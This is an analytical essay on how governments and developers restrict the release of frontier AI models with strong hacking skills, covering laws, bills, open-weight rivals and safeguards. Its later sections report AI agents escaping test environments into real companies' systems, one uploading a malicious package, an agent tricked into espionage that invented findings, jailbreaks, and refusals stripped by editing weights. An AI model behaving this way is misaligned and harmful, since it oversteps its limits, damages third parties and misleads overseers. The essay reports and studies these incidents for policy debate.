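There is much less evidence about other developers. Google and Microsoft agreed in May to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Google staged the release of Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn, and OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, but Google described its decision as a phased approach and OpenAI attributed the delay to its own Critical threshold. GPT-5.6 is therefore the only well-documented launch that a developer staged because the government asked, though there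 could be others, since the framework is secret.

### Where the government testers fit in

CAISI and AISI now test many important models before launch, and some of their work continues after it. AISI was still attacking Fable 5's safeguards when Anthropic released the model, and CAISI tested the repaired safeguards in June, before Fable 5 went back on sale. AISI's Zero Energy results may be from the most informative outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability, but AISI didn't publish them until 1 December, two weeks after the model went on sale.

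Under the executive order, the NSA makes the main US decision, and the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is one of several bodies that the lead agencies consult. The NSA probably knows more about real cyberattacks than any civilian office. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, argues that oversight still belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", Nolan reports. The June order supports her argument, because months later the public still can't judge whether the order was justified.

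The British institute's position is less certain. Conner asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, and Axios could not determine whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. Taken literally, the June order also barred AISI's British staff from Fable 5. But AISI tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its November launch, so American companies can evidently still share models with the institute.

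### Laws that already apply

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. The heaviest apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. It must also evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

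Developers don't need approval before launching a model in Europe, and the EU AI Act sets no minimum wait. But it lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. A European recall would therefore at least be based on a published law written for such models.

In the US, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around rules requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier safety. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time they deploy it. A company that launches a model every 23 days must often decide whether an upgrade is a substantial modification, but the law does not require it to delay a release once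 the report is ready.

Congress has considered replacing some state AI laws with a federal one. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June that would have suspended state laws on developing models for a period of three years. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that its sponsors split the 269-page draft into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. They put the safety rules for the most powerful models into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. As introduced, the act would have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

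### Three federal proposals

By December 2026 lawmakers had proposed stronger bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
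|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, the only Republican | Schiff | Trahan |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Control over release | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block them | A developer needs approval before each release of an advanced model | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
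| Limits on pace | CAISI can make companies set and keep limits on how fast capabilities grow | None described | None described |

Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Its effect on the pace of releases would depend on which upgrades need approval. If all of them did, the regulator would have to rule on about 16 Claude models a year at Anthropic's recent rate, and it would either delay releases or approve most upgrades with little scrutiny. If only large upgrades needed approval, companies would have a reason to split them into several smaller ones.

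The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three and the only one that deals directly with AI systems that build their successors. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, during which Anthropic alone would launch about 24 models at its recent rate. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders stopping a model would start almost immediately. Until the other measures start, the government might therefore have a clear legal power to stop a model but no standards to guide its use. Orders like the one in June would then have a firmer legal basis but would still be unpredictable.

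None of the three is close to becoming law. Democrats will control the new Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so any of the three will need a fair number of Republican votes and probably Trump's signature.

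Trump prefers voluntary measures. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with him that relies largely on internal and external auditors, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who depends on the developer for future business has some reason to be lenient, but the public would still learn more from outside audits than from the secret framework.

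### Proposals to slow the pace

Much of the pressure for slower progress comes from inside the industry. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have signed it, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides, who backs a bill in response. The letter asks for the means to slow down later, such as ways to check that other countries are slowing down too, but doesn't ask anyone to delay a particular model. The bill is similarly modest and would have CAISI monitor how well AI systems can develop their successors.

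On 12 September Amodei went further and called for slower progress. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed. Two days later Trump rejected the idea and called the claim that AI will take over the world a "hoax".

On 30 November, Amodei published an outline for legislation, which Common Dreams summarises in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Developers would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to employees'. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one.

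Amodei's wait keeps a company from using its strongest model to develop the next one, whereas a review before release happens after the model is finished and lets that work continue. If the company in the earlier example, which finishes a model every 70 days, could not start on the next model until the wait was over, the gap between models would grow to between 130 and 160 days. But its staff would keep working with older models, so the company would lose only the extra help that the newest one provides.

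The wait would probably have slowed Anthropic only slightly in 2026. In September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of development that it could attribute to AI, and the gain from one model to the next must be smaller than AI's total contribution. A wait would matter much more once models do most of the research, which is the situation Amodei wants to prepare for.

When the wait starts also matters. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, 42 days before its public announcement on 7 April. If the wait had started when staff first used the model, they could have begun using it to work on the next one some time between 25 April and 25 May. If the wait had started at the announcement, they would have had to hold off until June or July. Starting the wait at public release would also give companies a reason to release models sooner, and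 a rule that counted only public models would miss internal use completely.

Amodei opposes a full pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks slowing down is not enough, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. The two positions differ mainly on whether anyone can make such systems safe, since a 90-day wait only postpones the problem if nobody can.

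### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them, often to keep out competitors. Before the June order, David Sacks, who had been Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Kahn reports. On this view, a company that exaggerates the danger of its own products can persuade a government to adopt rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

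Anthropic says it wants strong rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Many of the proposals would also spare smaller firms. The original FRONTIER Act, for example, would have scaled its audits to a company's revenue and resources and put the lightest duties on firms that only use other companies' models. Anthropic's record since June also fits the charge badly in one respect, as Anthropic was the first company to lose a product because of the government's fears.

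The rules differ in how much they would favour leading companies. A compulsory wait before using a much stronger model would mainly slow the leaders and give everyone else time to catch up, so it would be a strange way to protect Anthropic's position. Risk assessments and resident evaluators cost small companies almost as much as large ones, so they could favour large companies unless the law exempts small ones. The August framework comes closest to what critics fear, since three leading companies commented on the draft and most others have never seen the result.

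The critics got better evidence in October, when Politico published a draft bill Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly asked for the government to have the power to block such releases. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or it may ask for more in essays than in private meetings. The text its lobbyists support in the new Congress will be better evidence of which explanation is right.

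## What restricting a release does and does not prevent

The argument for restricting a model such as Mythos Preview has four premises: the model gives attackers an ability they lack, they can't soon get that ability elsewhere, the developer's controls keep it from them in the meantime, and defenders use that time to repair their software. If any of these is false, customers lose a good deal and the restriction protects few people.

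### What attackers lacked

Anthropic worried more about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws than about its ability to find them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and then combine these into a complete attack.

The ability to find bugs alone was more widely available. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos. The security firm AISLE claimed that its system beat Mythos in several tests.

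The attackers in the best-documented AI-run attack did not use a model of this class. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using its coding agent for espionage. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the group tricked the agent into believing it was testing defences, then used it to attack about 30 companies and government bodies. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and sorting the stolen data. The group broke into only a few of its targets. It used mostly ordinary open-source tools, and people had to check the agent's work because the agent exaggerated and invented findings.

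Woodward and Rogoyski add that the AI-run campaigns seen so far got in through unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Attackers can use these weaknesses without a new browser exploit. A researcher quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) thought that many AI-written exploits in real attacks weren't very good, and that attackers weren't yet skilled enough with AI to do what they wanted.

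Cheap exploit writing could still put many more people at risk. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a small model from the Chinese company Z.ai, public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known one. The model combined the two into an exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and at a cost of $20.40, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. If someone waits a week to update their browser, an attacker has time for 21 such runs in a row.

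### The models used in real attacks

Restricting Mythos Preview would not have prevented the espionage campaign, because the group used a commercial product that was open to ordinary customers. It also would not have prevented a more recent campaign that used DeepSeek's model, whose weights are public. In October 2026, researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used the model to attack organisations in 14 countries, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

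These cases don't show whether restriction has kept the strongest models away from attackers or whether attackers haven't needed them. They may also misrepresent which models attackers prefer, because no developer can monitor a copy of an open model on a criminal's own computer. Anthropic could see the 2025 campaign because the agent ran on Anthropic's service, and the company has since expanded its detection and built better classifiers. Roye Bass, who studies ransomware at the security firm Halcyon, told Axios that criminals who used to buy jailbreaks and stolen access keys could now download Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and build their own tools.

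### How long the lead lasted

The usual estimate of the lead comes from Anthropic, which predicted in its Glasswing announcement of 2 June that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also a closed model, came close to Mythos Preview much sooner. OpenAI made it generally available about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI counts both among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. GPT-5.5 was somewhat weaker in AISI's simulated networks, and OpenAI's safeguards limited what the public could do with it, so its release only partly undermines the prediction.

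Open-weight models are the better test of what restricting a release prevents, because no company can keep safeguards on them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier in simulated networks. In 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI (2026) put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, a model from February. But AISI warned that its results didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

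*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 in joint tests but completed no exploits. It completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a weakly defended company network, in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, while the leading US models reached 28.5.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that, by Z.ai's own figures, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, where Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which gives credit for each step towards an exploit, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. Anthropic then counted only completed exploits on ExploitBench and found GLM-5.3 almost level with Mythos Preview.

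| Model | Release in 2026 | ExploitBench attempts ending in a full exploit | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April, restricted | 56 of 410 (14%) | Anthropic |
| GLM-5.2 | June, open weights | 0 of 41 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July, open weights | 0 of 41 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Leading US models | By July, closed | 20 of 41 on average (49%) | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August, open weights | 50 of 410 (12%) | Anthropic |

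Chance could easily explain the difference between 50 and 56. On a second test, run internally by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Kimi K3 and the smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero. In a session with human researchers, GLM-5.3 also found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files from a visitor's computer.

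Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Z.ai had planned to publish the weights two weeks after the announcement, around 28 August. That is 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It is also 87 days after Anthropic made its prediction, less than half the shorter estimate. The prediction was about many companies, though, and by this measure only one had such a model, so it could still turn out to be right about the others.

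By August, Mythos Preview was also no longer the most capable model. The leading US models had finished about half of the ExploitBench exploits in July, although the two sets of tests may not be strictly comparable. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios set by Irregular, while GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. CAISI estimates that GLM-5.3 is about four months behind leading US systems. A restriction therefore limits access to a given level of skill for only a few months, but defenders who keep getting the newest restricted models can stay ahead.

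The gap may widen again. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of their newest models, and Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. None of these steps affects GLM-5.3, because people have already downloaded it.

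### What distillation passes on

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, helps rivals catch up quickly. Restricting a model to vetted partners mostly prevents this, but releasing a public version makes it partly possible again. Fable 5 routes cyber requests to Opus 4.8, so a rival that collected Fable 5's answers would get few advanced exploits. The rival would still get a great deal of excellent code, and a model that learns to program well tends to get better at hacking too.

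The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. If Moonshot trained the model partly on answers from public American models, Kimi K3 would have learned from what was in those answers but not from what safeguards kept out of them. The test results fit this explanation, but they would also fit if Moonshot hadn't put much effort into exploits.

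GLM-5.3 finished exploits only a month later. A lab doesn't need a stronger model to learn from for this step, because it can train a model on exploits that a computer checks. Distillation probably saves rivals time on general ability. Preventing it would slow them down, but is unlikely on its own to stop them from building a Mythos-class model.

### Safeguards that users can remove

Tom's Hardware reports that unmodified GLM-5.3 refuses harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models do. But Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests with simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models. Anthropic also altered GLM-5.3's weights to remove its refusals. The altered model refused only 6% of harmful requests and could still do most of its normal work.

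Safety training is cheap to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites earlier research that removed it from a model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200 of computing. The paper concludes that safety tests on an original model reveal little about modified copies. Running the full GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes expensive hardware, which will deter some amateurs but not a state or a rich criminal group.

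Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights to test and strengthen its controls, and that it also warned organisations about flaws in their systems. Two weeks is enough for a well-staffed company to make urgent repairs, but it is far shorter than the 90 days Anthropic normally gives maintainers before it publishes a flaw.

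### What defenders could do in 143 days

The same 90 days take up most of the lead that Mythos Preview gave defenders. If a Glasswing member reported a flaw after 30 May, the maintainer could still have been within the normal deadline when the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. If a flaw was reported on the first day and patched on the last day allowed, users had only 53 days to install the patch before the weights came out.

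Defenders who control their own software, such as Mozilla with Firefox, used the restriction period well. Volunteer maintainers mostly could not because they had too few people, and a longer restriction would have done little to change that.

Open models also help defenders, particularly those not admitted to any restricted programme. A Security, an Israeli firm, tested seven models on finding flaws it had planted in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them per run, more than any other model, at $0.81 per confirmed flaw. The closed models, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, cost between $9.54 and $31.85 per flaw. These costs leave out part of a full scan, and the test included no Claude model. The test covered finding and confirming web flaws, which is easier than attacking a modern browser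 but may be the most useful skill for a small company that wants to check its website.

### Accidents before release

Restricting a model's public release does not control what the model does while its developer is testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI ran several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. According to The Decoder, the models obtained login details, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face. The Decoder also reported that Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself.

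Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cyber tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, the restricted Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests. Kimi K3 also broke out of an AISI test environment, but it didn't try to attack other companies' websites.

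Woodward and Rogoyski argue that OpenAI's models followed their instructions and had not "gone rogue", as is commonly said. They blame the people who switched off safeguards without properly isolating the environment. They think regulators focus too much on the terms of public release and too little on how companies deploy and contain their models.

Anthropic judged the models more harshly in its own four incidents, calling their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The two explanations are compatible. Better isolation would probably have prevented all of these break-ins, but when isolation fails, the outcome depends on whether the model stops once it notices that the target is real.

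These are also only the accidents that companies chose to reveal. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the US has no comprehensive federal rule guaranteeing public disclosure. China requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Technical papers from Chinese labs describe agents that misused network access or crashed internal systems, but none reports a break-in at another organisation.

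### Models that stay inside the company

On 24 November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

If a company keeps a model internal, customers can't misuse or jailbreak it, and rivals can't train on its answers. But Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The company's staff would still give it work on real systems, thieves could still steal its weights, and the summer's accidents involved no customers.

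Internal use also hides the model from outsiders, as it did with Mythos Preview for six weeks. A company that kept such a model internal for a year could use it to build several successors while customers, regulators and rival researchers were still judging AI by much weaker products. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, so it might never have to publish one for a model it never sold. Amodei's proposal for risk assessments before internal use would partly fill this gap.

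Defenders would lose out too, unless the company gave selected organisations access, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. A model that nobody can buy earns money only through the products it helps to build. Companies with large computing bills may find that hard to sustain.

### Marketing and power

Some critics think the warnings about dangerous models are partly advertising. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest one might class them as "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", an old term for frightening customers to win business. They connect the warnings to the companies' need to pay for increasingly expensive training. Tom's Hardware raises a similar point about the GLM-5.3 tests, noting that Anthropic was considering a share offering when it criticised a free competitor.

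Outside tests show that the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks is real, so the warnings were not mainly advertising. AISI confirmed that Mythos Preview could complete attacks that earlier models could not, and Mozilla fixed the flaws that Mythos Preview found. CAISI and Irregular, neither of which sells a rival model, both found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest open model they had tested for cyberattacks. The companies' interests are a better reason to doubt their comparisons of safeguards, such as Anthropic's finding that the techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude.

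The complaint about concentrated power is harder to answer. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the US and China control about 90% of frontier computing power. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June showed allied countries that they could lose access to a model within days, without notice. A hospital or power company abroad that relied on Fable 5 for cyber defence would have had no say in the decision.

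Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one form of insurance, since nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. China's proposed export ban supports their warning that this insurance is more exposed to politics than people assume. Under the draft, China could also limit foreign use of models it considers "world-leading". Countries with no developers of closed or open models could then lose access to the best closed models and the best new open ones.

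Toh and Jain want regulators or national safety institutes, instead of developers, to decide who may use the most capable models. This would make the decisions more accountable, but if the institutes that mattered were in Washington and Beijing, other countries would not gain much influence.

### Whether the releases came too soon

The opposite criticism is that companies opened these models to the public too early. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI president Greg Brockman warned about open-weight models with nearly the best cyber skills. Z.ai can't withdraw GLM-5.3's weights, so the case for a longer wait was strong. With two more months, Z.ai's partners could have repaired many more flaws, and the company would have lost little except an early lead over other open models.

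Fable 5 is a less clear case. It went on sale 80 days before the expected publication of GLM-5.3's weights, and for 19 of those days nobody could use it. During the other 61 days, a serious jailbreak would have given attackers skills that no open model offered. Waiting for GLM-5.3 would not have removed this risk, because the model underneath Fable 5 was still better at exploits. A company that always waited for open models to catch up could never sell anything better than what people could already download.

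Testing the safeguards is therefore a stronger reason for delay. AISI's testers were still making progress against Fable 5 when Anthropic released it. A few more weeks would have shown whether they could get from parts of an attack to a complete one, and Anthropic could have fixed any weakness they found before other people could look for it.
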